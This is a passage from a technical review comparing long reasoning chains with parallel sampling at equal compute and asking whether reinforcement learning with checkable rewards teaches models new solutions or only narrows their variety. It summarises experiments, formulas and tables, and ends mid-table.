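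The same caution applies to words like "wait". Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, found twice as many of them in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's wrong responses as in its right ones. When they stopped the model from writing such words, its accuracy on MATH500 barely changed and its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. Compared with the word counts, this experiment is better evidence that much of the hesitation was unnecessary, at least in a small model on problems of this kind.

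Extra thinking can also help. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that prompting models to reconsider raised their accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%, but added only 0.45 points on crosswords and almost nothing on a sliding-block puzzle. The models rarely changed approach without such a prompt. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a long input made two models cut their reasoning short on olympiad problems. Telling them to check everything again improved their answers, and improved them more when the researchers also removed the long input. So extra thinking is more likely to help a model that stopped too soon than one that had already finished.

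### Newer models

The experiments on written chains mostly used small open models or leading 2025 models since overtaken by newer ones. The 2026 studies reproduce several of the findings, but many also used small open models or older ones such as DeepSeek-R1. These studies do not show how systematically the strongest current models search.

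## With equal compute, is one long chain better than many independent samples?

A long chain of thought can be worth generating even if it is repetitive, as long as independent samples with the same compute would do worse. Three studies reached different results. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) found that small models trained to backtrack did worse than parallel sampling on one puzzle and better on another. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found that five open models did better by revising their answers than by voting over independent ones in 43 of 45 settings. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that independent samples did better on both mathematics and code. Each study held a different quantity equal when comparing the methods, which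 probably explains much of the disagreement.

### What counts as equal compute

Researchers have compared methods at equal numbers of solutions, tokens or arithmetic operations, and at equal price. Which method does better can depend on which of these is held equal.

Tokens are an imperfect unit because they cost more later in a chain. To write a new token, a transformer's attention layers compare it with every token before it. Qin and colleagues estimate the arithmetic for a chain of T tokens as

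L × [cT + d × T(T + 1)/2],

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model, and c is the work per token in each layer that does not depend on the length of the text. N separate chains cost N times as much. In their 17-million-parameter model, c is about 2.2 million and d is 512. One chain of 4,096 tokens therefore takes about 43% more arithmetic than 16 chains of 256 tokens, although the total number of tokens is the same.

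This extra compute builds up more slowly in larger models, because c grows roughly with the square of d, but their chains are also much longer. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that once a 36-billion-parameter model's answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, one step of reinforcement learning took about four hours on 256 A100 processors.

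A compute budget can also mean either a limit or the amount actually used, and it may or may not include the compute used to choose among samples. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 earlier comparisons. Seven used a model to judge candidate answers, and only two of those seven counted the judging as part of the budget.

Even when two methods get equal compute, the one that does better at one budget may do worse at another. Hariri and colleagues define test-time scaling as a curve of performance against budget, which need not keep rising, so the curves for two methods can cross.

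### Backtracking on Countdown and Sudoku

Qin and colleagues trained models from scratch on Countdown and on hard 9 × 9 Sudoku grids with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. A conventional program produced the training examples by depth-first search. On Countdown, where four starting numbers allow 1,152 search paths, the program attempted 500,000 games and solved only 57%, partly because a rule of thumb sometimes made it abandon the right branch. On Sudoku, it also used seven common human strategies and solved 98% of three million puzzles.

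For each game, a backtracking model learned to reproduce the whole search as text, including the dead ends. A direct model learned from the same records, but with only the correct path kept. The Countdown models had 17 million parameters and the Sudoku models had 38 million. They were tested on 200 new problems per game. The backtracking model wrote one chain of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model wrote n independent solutions and received credit if any of them was correct. The researchers matched compute by counting arithmetic operations, including the extra attention computation that a long chain requires.

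The direct model did consistently better than the backtracking model on Countdown and consistently worse on Sudoku. In both games, the direct model gained about the same amount from each doubling of its compute, while the backtracking model gained less and less.

The direct model's win on Countdown depends on having a verifier. When the researchers took a majority vote over its solutions instead, accuracy stayed close to that of a single attempt. A Countdown game often has several correct solutions, which split the vote.

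Training limited the backtracking model's performance on Countdown. The model learned to imitate the search program's wrong turns, so it tended to visit many dead ends on the same games where the program did. The direct model solved most of its games within ten attempts, far fewer than the number of dead ends the program visited. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies improved the backtracking model, but not enough to overtake the direct one.

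The backtracking model also wrote out steps that it could have computed internally. When the researchers cut one step of each search from the training records, the resulting model solved 124 of the 200 games instead of 102, about as many as the direct model.

Model size did not change which method did better in tests of four sizes from 3 to 144 million parameters. On Countdown, the direct model improved with size but the backtracking model did not, apparently because its success rate was already close to that of the program it imitated. On Sudoku, both improved and backtracking stayed ahead, though its lead was smaller at larger compute budgets.

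Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to search depth. Countdown with four numbers takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. To test this, they made Countdown deeper by joining two games, so that the player has to reach an intermediate number before the final target. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets disappeared. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, and the 38-million-parameter backtracking model's lead shrank. With 17 million parameters, the Sudoku result was unclear.

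Depth is a plausible cause, because an independent sample has to get every step right in a single attempt, as in the earlier example of several barriers in a row. But the original comparison also varied the quality of the training searches, which nearly always succeeded for Sudoku but failed 43% of the time for Countdown.

Reinforcement learning removed much of this handicap. The researchers trained the Countdown models further with GRPO on the same games as before. The backtracking model improved at every budget and solved nearly 70% of the test games with 4,096 tokens, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from. These gains brought it roughly level with the direct model's performance before reinforcement learning. The games it failed on were also no longer the same ones the program failed on, which suggests that it had found other ways to search.

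The direct model, by contrast, now solved just over 40% of the games on its first attempt, but these were games it could already solve within 64 attempts. Its solutions also became less varied, so further samples added little. This change clearly helped users with only enough compute for one short answer, but it made the model a worse source of samples for a verifier.

### Revising answers against voting over them

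Sharma and Chopra tested two GPT-OSS models, two Qwen3 models and Kimi-K2 without further training. The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and the GPQA science test. In the parallel condition, a model made three, six or nine independent attempts, and a vote chose the final answer. In the sequential condition, it made the same number of attempts, but each attempt after the first began with the earlier reasoning in its context and an instruction to look for gaps and errors. The final answer was again chosen by a vote over all the attempts.

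Every attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens, so six attempts had a combined limit of 24,576 tokens in either condition. Revision won in 43 of the 45 combinations of model, benchmark and number of attempts, with one tie and one loss. These are the results for the largest Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion parameters:

| Attempts | AIME 2025, revision | AIME 2025, parallel | GPQA, revision | GPQA, parallel |
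|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.0% | 23.3% | 79.3% | 64.7% |
| 6 | 76.7% | 30.0% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| 9 | 70.0% | 36.7% | 79.8% | 69.2% |

With six attempts on AIME 2025, the difference is 14 of 30 problems, which is far too large to be due to chance. In many of the other AIME comparisons, the difference is only one to four problems. The 45 settings also reuse the same five models and three sets of questions, so their results are not independent.

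Some of the wins are also doubtful because the reported scores are inconsistent. In the main results, GPT-OSS-120B with six attempts on AIME 2024 scores 66.7% with revision and 56.7% with parallel voting. But in a separate comparison of seven ways to weight the revised answers, revision scores at most 56.7% in the same setting, which would only tie parallel voting. A plain majority vote over the revisions scores 50.0%.

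The comparison of voting rules contains evidence that later attempts were better than early ones. Rules that gave more weight to later answers usually matched or came close to the best result, while a rule that strongly favoured the earliest answers was among the best in only 17% of settings. The most successful rule weighted each answer by the inverse of its average entropy, so answers the model wrote with more certainty counted more.

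### Independent samples against revised ones

Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models and Gemini 2.5 on the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They compared the two methods at equal numbers of solutions, with up to eight in sequence. Each solution from the open models had to fit into a context of about 32,000 tokens, while Gemini had no limit on its thinking.

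When revising, the model saw either only its latest solution or all its earlier ones, and its final solution counted as the answer. With independent samples, the answer was the majority vote in mathematics and the solution that passed the most tests in code. Independent samples did better than revision in both subjects. In mathematics, simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find problems with its previous response. When asked to find problems, some Qwen3 models became less accurate over successive rounds.

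The researchers then tested three possible explanations. One was that the parallel method might have won only because it combined several answers, while the sequential method relied on the last. On mathematics, voting over the revised answers did not improve accuracy. On code, some revisions had broken a program that was already correct, so choosing among all the revisions narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap grew when the researchers used the hidden tests that decide correctness to choose among solutions. This better verifier helped the independent samples more because they contained more to choose from.

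Longer contexts did not explain the gap either. When the model saw only its latest solution, its input was about as short as for an independent sample, but it still did worse. To test the effect of length more directly, the researchers added irrelevant code to the prompt before Gemini 2.5 Flash solved each programming problem. Single solutions were correct 63.2% of the time with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code and 62.2% of the time with none. The share of problems with at least one correct solution among eight was 77.8% in both cases. But irrelevant code is easy to ignore, so this test does not show that a long record of the model's own mistakes is harmless.

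The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration, and the researchers found several signs of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash used far fewer thinking tokens once it had earlier solutions in its context, eventually averaging under 2,000. Its successive solutions were also more alike. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, its independent programs averaged 0.877, while programs written with all the earlier ones in context averaged 0.966. All the other models they measured showed the same pattern. On one AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in two successive solutions, using nearly the same mistaken argument.

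Another experiment separated the effect of earlier solutions from the effect of working in sequence. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a few solutions one after another, then drew several independent continuations from that point. A single continuation was more accurate than a fresh attempt, but drawing more continuations barely helped, whereas drawing more fresh attempts did help. The earlier solutions had improved the typical answer but made the answers less varied.

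Good feedback could restore some of that variety. When the researchers showed the models which hidden tests their programs had failed, revision matched independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. Users would rarely have this feedback, since it comes from the tests that define a correct answer.

### Why the studies disagree

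| Study | What was equal | How answers were chosen | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Arithmetic operations | Perfect check | Parallel on Countdown, one chain on Sudoku |
| Sharma and Chopra | Limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt | Vote | Revision |
| Gu and colleagues | Number of solutions | Vote for mathematics, tests for code | Parallel |

The conflict between the last two studies is sharper because both used AIME 2025 and existing models. The most likely explanation is the limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt, although neither paper tested this. Suppose a problem takes 8,000 tokens to solve. Six independent attempts of 4,096 tokens would all run out before reaching an answer. A model given its unfinished work may continue it and finish on the second attempt. Revision would then do better because it allows a longer calculation, even if it never corrects a mistake.

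Several results fit this explanation. Sharma and Chopra excluded attempts without a valid answer from the vote, so cutting off many attempts would leave few votes to count. Averaged over models and numbers of attempts, revision led by 18 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025, but by only 4.5 on the multiple-choice science questions, which probably need less working. In *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B wrote an average of about 17,600 tokens per attempt on AIME 2025, more than four times Sharma and Chopra's limit. However, that model was in its thinking mode, and the versions of Qwen3 that Sharma and Chopra used probably write less.

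A fairer test would divide the 24,576 tokens into two independent attempts of 12,288, or at least report how many attempts reached the limit. Sharma and Chopra came closer to this in a smaller experiment with one Qwen3 model on the science questions, where they varied the total budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and forced the model to use all of it. Revision led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget, so the cap may explain the largest differences but not all differences.

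The comparison by Gu and colleagues is biased in the other direction, because eight revised solutions used less compute than eight independent ones. The model used fewer thinking tokens after the first solution. The researchers interpret the shorter thinking as a reluctance to explore, but the model may also have made more mistakes because it did less calculation. Separating these explanations would require revised attempts as long as the independent ones.

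The studies also differ in how much of its earlier work the model received. Sharma and Chopra gave it the previous reasoning with each new attempt. Gu and colleagues mostly gave it only the finished solution, or a summary of the thinking in Gemini's case, so it had less working to continue from. This could matter a great deal if the earlier attempt ran out of tokens, and less if it reached a wrong conclusion.

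Some disagreement on small benchmarks is also noise. A single run on 30 questions with an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Gu and colleagues drew 64 independent solutions per problem and repeated their sequences eight times, which reduces the noise from sampling solutions but not the noise from having only 30 questions.

### Votes often settle before the chains finish

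A majority vote over complete chains also wastes parallel compute. Zheng and colleagues interrupted parallel chains from Qwen3 models every 500 tokens, made each one answer immediately, and recorded the most common answer. On average, the final winning answer first became the most common only 31% of the way through the longest chain.

Part of the reason is that chains vary greatly in length. With 64 chains from Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the longest averaged about 30,700 tokens, compared with an overall average of 17,600. A vote can also be decided before every chain finishes. If 33 of 64 chains have given the same answer, the other 31 cannot change the result. The experiments on early commitment also showed that a chain's answer may be fixed long before the chain ends.

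Parallel-Probe uses this to stop early. It ends all the chains once the leading answer has stayed the same for a set number of checks, and it drops any single chain whose answer keeps differing from the leading one. It does neither during a warm-up period, because early votes are unreliable. Across three mathematics contests with Qwen3-8B, it reduced total tokens by 25% and the length of the longest chain by 32%. Accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 68.6% for the full vote. Stopping each chain when its own answer stopped changing lowered accuracy to 63.2%.

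The method saved less than the 31% figure might suggest, because there is no way to know in advance which leading answer will stay ahead. With Qwen3-1.7B, it also lowered average accuracy from 47.0% to 45.1%. It cannot recover a correct answer that only a minority of chains reach, and it may remove that answer by dropping chains that disagree.

An older method saved more tokens by drawing one chain at a time and stopping once agreement was strong enough. With Qwen3-8B, it matched the accuracy of the full vote with 64% fewer tokens. But because the chains ran one after another, the user had to wait for about 12 times as many tokens to be generated in sequence.

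Comparisons that give a plain vote the same budget as a long chain therefore tend to understate what parallel sampling can do. Zheng and colleagues also found that the best way to divide a fixed budget was often between the extremes of one long chain and many short ones. They tested Qwen3-0.6B on AIME 2024 with total budgets between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, varying how many chains shared each budget. Accuracy changed substantially with the division, and neither more chains nor longer ones were always better.

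### Comparisons on newer models

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that once independent sampling has solved the problems on which a model often succeeds, each further problem may take exponentially more samples. Beyond that point, the paper argues, extra compute has to go into individual answers.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared giving a whole token budget to one run with splitting it evenly among up to ten independent runs. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The model could submit answers repeatedly within a run, and the run succeeded if any of them was correct. A group of ten succeeded if any run did. The table gives average success rates at the largest budget and the approximate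 total budget at which ten runs overtook one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Tokens before ten runs did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
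| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

On the last three benchmarks, the model uses tools over many steps, and a run that is too short ends before it can succeed. This resembles the graph problems where short chains failed no matter how many were sampled. Once each run had enough tokens to finish, independent attempts helped on the three benchmarks too.

On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from independent runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The trend is informative, but it rests on six models and, for FrontierMath, only 12 problems.

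The gains at the largest budget are also somewhat overstated. The test stopped a run when the model kept submitting answers with the same meaning. On Humanity's Last Exam, when the model received no feedback, 98% of runs ended this way and 2% used up their tokens. A single run therefore often left most of its budget unspent, while ten runs together could use more of it. The success rates for ten runs are also pass@k figures, so a user would need a reliable verifier to achieve them.

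Yang and colleagues compared parallel sampling with revision without assuming that the best answer is always chosen. Their benchmark, SELF-POT, limits each method to a multiple of the budget for one attempt, which is a generous 131,072 tokens in mathematics and programming. Every call to the model counts towards the limit, including calls that choose or criticise answers. In the largest parallel method, a model writes three answers, reads them all and picks one. In the revision method, it writes one answer, criticises it and revises it if it finds a fault. Only two of the five low-cost models had a context window long enough for revision.

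On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7% with one attempt, 80.0% with revision and 86.7% with the parallel method. The parallel method cost 17.6 cents per problem and revision cost 9.6 cents, because a model revising its answer stops early if it finds no fault. Qwen3-Next scored 51.7% with one attempt and 50.0% with either method. Across both models, revision corrected one wrong answer, correctly filled in one missing answer and made one right answer wrong.

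Revision therefore changed very little when the first attempt had a generous limit, which supports the idea that the short limit inflated revision's advantage in the earlier study. Revision did more harm in tasks where the model acts in other apps, and a review after every two steps reduced the number of these tasks that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed from 78 to 55 out of 160.

In the same experiments, the success of parallel sampling depended heavily on how the final answer was selected. On programming problems, selection by the five models' judgements produced 376 correct submissions out of 500, fewer than single attempts did. The judge often returned no usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Selecting with the example tests supplied with each problem, instead of the judge, raised it to 453, close to the 457 cases in which at least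 one of the three programs was correct. The generated programs were the same each time, so a poor selection rule could easily make parallel sampling look ineffective.

Revision may also work better in models trained to do it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write programs, judge them and revise those it judged wrong. Their full system runs 16 independent threads, each with up to 16 rounds of checking and revision, and returns the program that the model rates highest in its own checks. On 456 hard programming problems, this single program was correct as often as at least one of 16 ordinary attempts from the underlying model. The system needed no outside verifier, but it used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, the same number as 76 attempts of 100,000 tokens each. Because the system combines revision with parallel sampling, the result does not show how much each contributed.

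A user on a fixed budget may do better to buy a stronger model than to use either method. On SELF-POT's mathematics problems, a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost 10.3 cents and was right 95% of the time, which was cheaper and more accurate than three answers and a judgement from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its peak price. On programming, the order was reversed, and one attempt by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99% of the problems for 1.3 cents each.

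## Does training teach a model to explore, or only to favour answers it could already find?

In the Countdown experiments, reinforcement learning improved the direct model's first attempts but made its solutions less varied. Similar results in mathematics, programming and formal proof have led some researchers to conclude that this training only makes a model favour answers it could already find. But other researchers have trained models to solve problems on which every earlier attempt had failed.

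### How checkable rewards work

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, often 8 or 16. The program gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. In GRPO, the direction and strength of the adjustment depend on

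A = (reward − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight solutions are correct, A is 1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

This procedure can reduce variety even among correct solutions. Suppose one correct approach has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.02. A group of eight includes the first approach 94% of the time and the second only 15% of the time. The first therefore gains probability much more often, partly by taking it from the second, which then appears even less often in later groups. The reward does not prevent this, because it is no higher for a new correct approach than for a familiar one.

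### Better at one attempt, worse at many

A similar trade-off can occur between problems. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0. The table shows pass@k averaged over the two problems.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
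| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at the seventh attempt.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models won at one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

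| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the share solved in one attempt rose mostly during the first 150 training steps, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell mostly after that.

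The trained models also solved few problems that their base models could not. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. This fits Karan and Du's finding that sampling from a base model's power distribution can come close to the accuracy of a trained model. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

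With so many attempts, some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the chains that had reached correct answers on the GSM8K problems each model rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but these samples are too small to rule out substantial guessing. The programming results are more convincing, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

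Later work supports the view that training often makes existing solutions more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong under greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but much more of the gain came from better formatting.

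### The first move narrows most

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point in a solution where variety disappears. They used Countdown because a program can list every correct solution. In one run, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. Between training steps 50 and 275, its single-attempt success rate rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of all correct solutions it found in 320 attempts per problem fell from 34% to 11%.

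Most of the change was in how the model began its solutions, before the first calculation. It increasingly favoured certain openings, such as starting with a particular number and multiplying. It became less likely to use other openings but better at completing solutions from them. When Zhou and Li supplied an opening that the model rarely chose, it completed a solution 21% of the time at the end of the run, compared with 11% at step 50.

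Prompting the model to use a different method did not restore the lost variety. Blending some of the final model's layers with their earlier versions from step 50 raised the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing accuracy on a single attempt.

This experiment also shows that training can first widen and then narrow what a model finds. Pass@256 rose from 23% for the base model to 60% at step 50, then fell to 39%. The base model scored low partly because fewer than 3% of its outputs were in a valid format, but comparing only the start and end of the run would still have hidden the later drop.

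### A bias towards likely answers

Lucky guesses can't pass as formal proofs, because a program checks every step. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in the formal language Lean. The trained model did much better than its base version with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with hundreds.

To find out why, the researchers ranked the correct proofs for each theorem by their probability under the base model. Training usually made the most probable proofs more likely but almost never did so for the least probable ones, a pattern they call rank bias. This matters because making rare proofs more likely has the most effect on pass@k when k is large. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more likely. For a theorem the model proved in half its attempts, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 was already almost 100%.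 For a theorem it proved in 1 of 512 attempts on average, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

Their correction gives less reward to the more probable proofs. If a group has G attempts, ranked from 0 for the most probable, a correct proof earns

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G,

and a wrong one still earns zero. With 32 attempts, the reward for a correct proof ranges from 0.75 for the most probable to 0.99 for the least probable. A second remedy is to update the model more than once on each group. GRPO limits how far a single batch can raise a solution's probability, so once the likely proofs have reached that limit, further updates act mainly on the rare ones. This makes each update stage take longer.

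With 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems, the unchanged base model solved 7,707. A model training with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and one training with both remedies solved 8,065. Each theorem was new to the model when it made its attempts, so these figures do not reflect memorised proofs. All three had the same number of attempts, but the comparison does not account for the compute used in training.

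In a larger run, the model trained with the corrected method proved 88.8% of held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the base model. But DeepSeek's version, trained with GRPO on different data, proved 87.5% and did slightly better than the corrected method on a standard benchmark. Ordinary training therefore does not always reduce the success rate over many attempts, and the choice of training problems may matter as much as the correction.

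*CoRPO* (2025) describes another remedy from earlier work, penalising wrong solutions without rewarding correct ones. This improved pass@k for every k, whereas rewarding only correct solutions reduced variety.

### Losses can hide gains

Average pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number became unsolvable.

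They attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by that increase multiplied by

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

At p = 1/8 and k = 256, this factor is practically zero. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that once a problem has had one success in eight attempts, further training on it cannot noticeably improve pass@256 but can still reduce variety. Their claim is slightly too strong, because one success in eight may be luck. A problem with p = 0.01 has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is about 92%, which leaves some room for improvement.

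Their experiments support the broader point. On two difficult benchmarks, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. In their setup, a wrong solution scores −1 instead of 0, so even when every attempt fails, training can still steer the model away from the solutions it tried.

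### Longer and broader training

Another objection to the pessimistic view is that most of these training runs were short. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers used a method called ProRL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. They reported success on some puzzles where the base model had done badly, but progress eventually levelled off.

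*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training the ProRL model after 3,000 steps and raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. Larger groups of attempts should help preserve rare solutions, because a correct solution can become less likely if it is missing from a group while the model is rewarded for other solutions. A solution with probability 0.01 is missing from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512.

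| Continued training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |

The larger groups did better in slightly less time on the same hardware. At equal training compute, however, their average advantage with one attempt per problem was only a third of a percentage point across more than 10,000 problem instances. This is good evidence that larger groups improve training, but we cannot tell from single attempts whether the model now solves problems it previously could not.

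### Problems the base model never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of new abilities. The researchers adapted a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured patterns, and invented a programming language for the solutions so that the model could not have seen them before. On one family of these puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems before training, even with 128 attempts at each, and all of them afterwards.

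Ordinary GRPO failed on these puzzles because the model never produced a correct program to learn from. The researchers therefore first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This soon stopped helping, and the model still wrote fully correct programs less than 1% of the time. They then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

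The base model failed in all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000, though not necessarily zero. Sampling was therefore not a practical alternative. The result also depended on partial credit, which a problem with only a right or wrong final answer does not offer. In related tests on simulating bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and combine skills, but they did badly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) similarly finds that a strategy learned through reinforcement learning can fail outside the domain of the training problems.

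Easier problems can also give a model its first success. *h1* (2025) joins short problems into longer and longer chains, and reports that the model learned reasoning its base version did not produce even in very many attempts.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model instead. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, the trained models solved 226. They also failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

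The gains in this study are hard to interpret because the base scores are surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of MATH500 problems in one attempt, while Theodoropoulos and colleagues measured 83.9% with ordinary sampling. Short output limits or formatting errors could explain the gap, and training may have fixed those faults instead of teaching the model new mathematics. The model also learned partly from a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that this can extend the range of problems a model solves.

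### Rewarding the whole group

Several newer methods train models to succeed across many attempts. One approach rewards a group of solutions if any of them is correct, which trains the model for pass@k instead of pass@1. This puts more weight on problems the model rarely solves. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, a small increase in p raises pass@16 about 150 times as much on a problem with p = 0.02 as on one with p = 0.3, whereas it raises pass@1 equally on both. The reward still gives the model nothing to learn from if it never finds a correct solution.

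Another approach is to stop training on a problem once further updates would help little. Chen and colleagues estimate how much each problem can still add to pass@k and concentrate updates on the problems that can add the most. They report higher average pass@k over a wide range of k.

### Learning to branch within one response

A model can also learn to explore several approaches in a single response. In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write a special tag to start branching. A program then has the model write several continuations. The model summarises them and resumes its main line of reasoning.

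The model first had to learn the format, which ordinary text almost never contains. A stronger model could write suitable examples for 83.7% of the easy GSM8K problems but for none of a harder set. The researchers therefore taught the format on easy problems, then used reinforcement learning on those problems, rewarding only correct answers that included branching. Finally, they trained the model on hard problems and rewarded accuracy alone.

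The branching model averaged 48.9% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for ordinary GRPO. The 8.4% improvement in the paper's abstract is this 3.8-point difference relative to GRPO's score. The comparison did not control for the number of tokens per answer, and the branching model had also learned from a stronger model's examples. It branched in only 27.3% of its answers, so branching is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

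During training, the branches moved towards the end of the response. The model first used them to look for a solution, but later it mostly found one in its main line of reasoning and used the branches to check it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this later use is safer when only the final answer earns a reward.

Branching may still help during training, even if the model later stops using it. In another experiment, the researchers encouraged branching for 200 steps and then rewarded only accuracy. Branching became less common, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME peaked at 25.6%, compared with about 18% for the baseline. They argue that the early exploration kept the model's weights from settling into a local optimum. This is plausible, but the evidence is a peak score on a 30-problem test.

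### Planning different approaches first

Branches are of little use if they all repeat the same idea. In *OPE* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes four outlines of different approaches and then a separate solution for each. It writes the outlines one after another so that it can avoid repeating earlier ones. Training alternates between two stages. The first rewards a set of outlines by how often the solutions based on them are correct, and the second rewards the solutions themselves.

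The baseline wrote four independent solutions. It had the same number of introductory examples and training steps, although the outline stage needs extra solutions to score each set of outlines. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Independent solutions | Outlines first |
|---|---|---|
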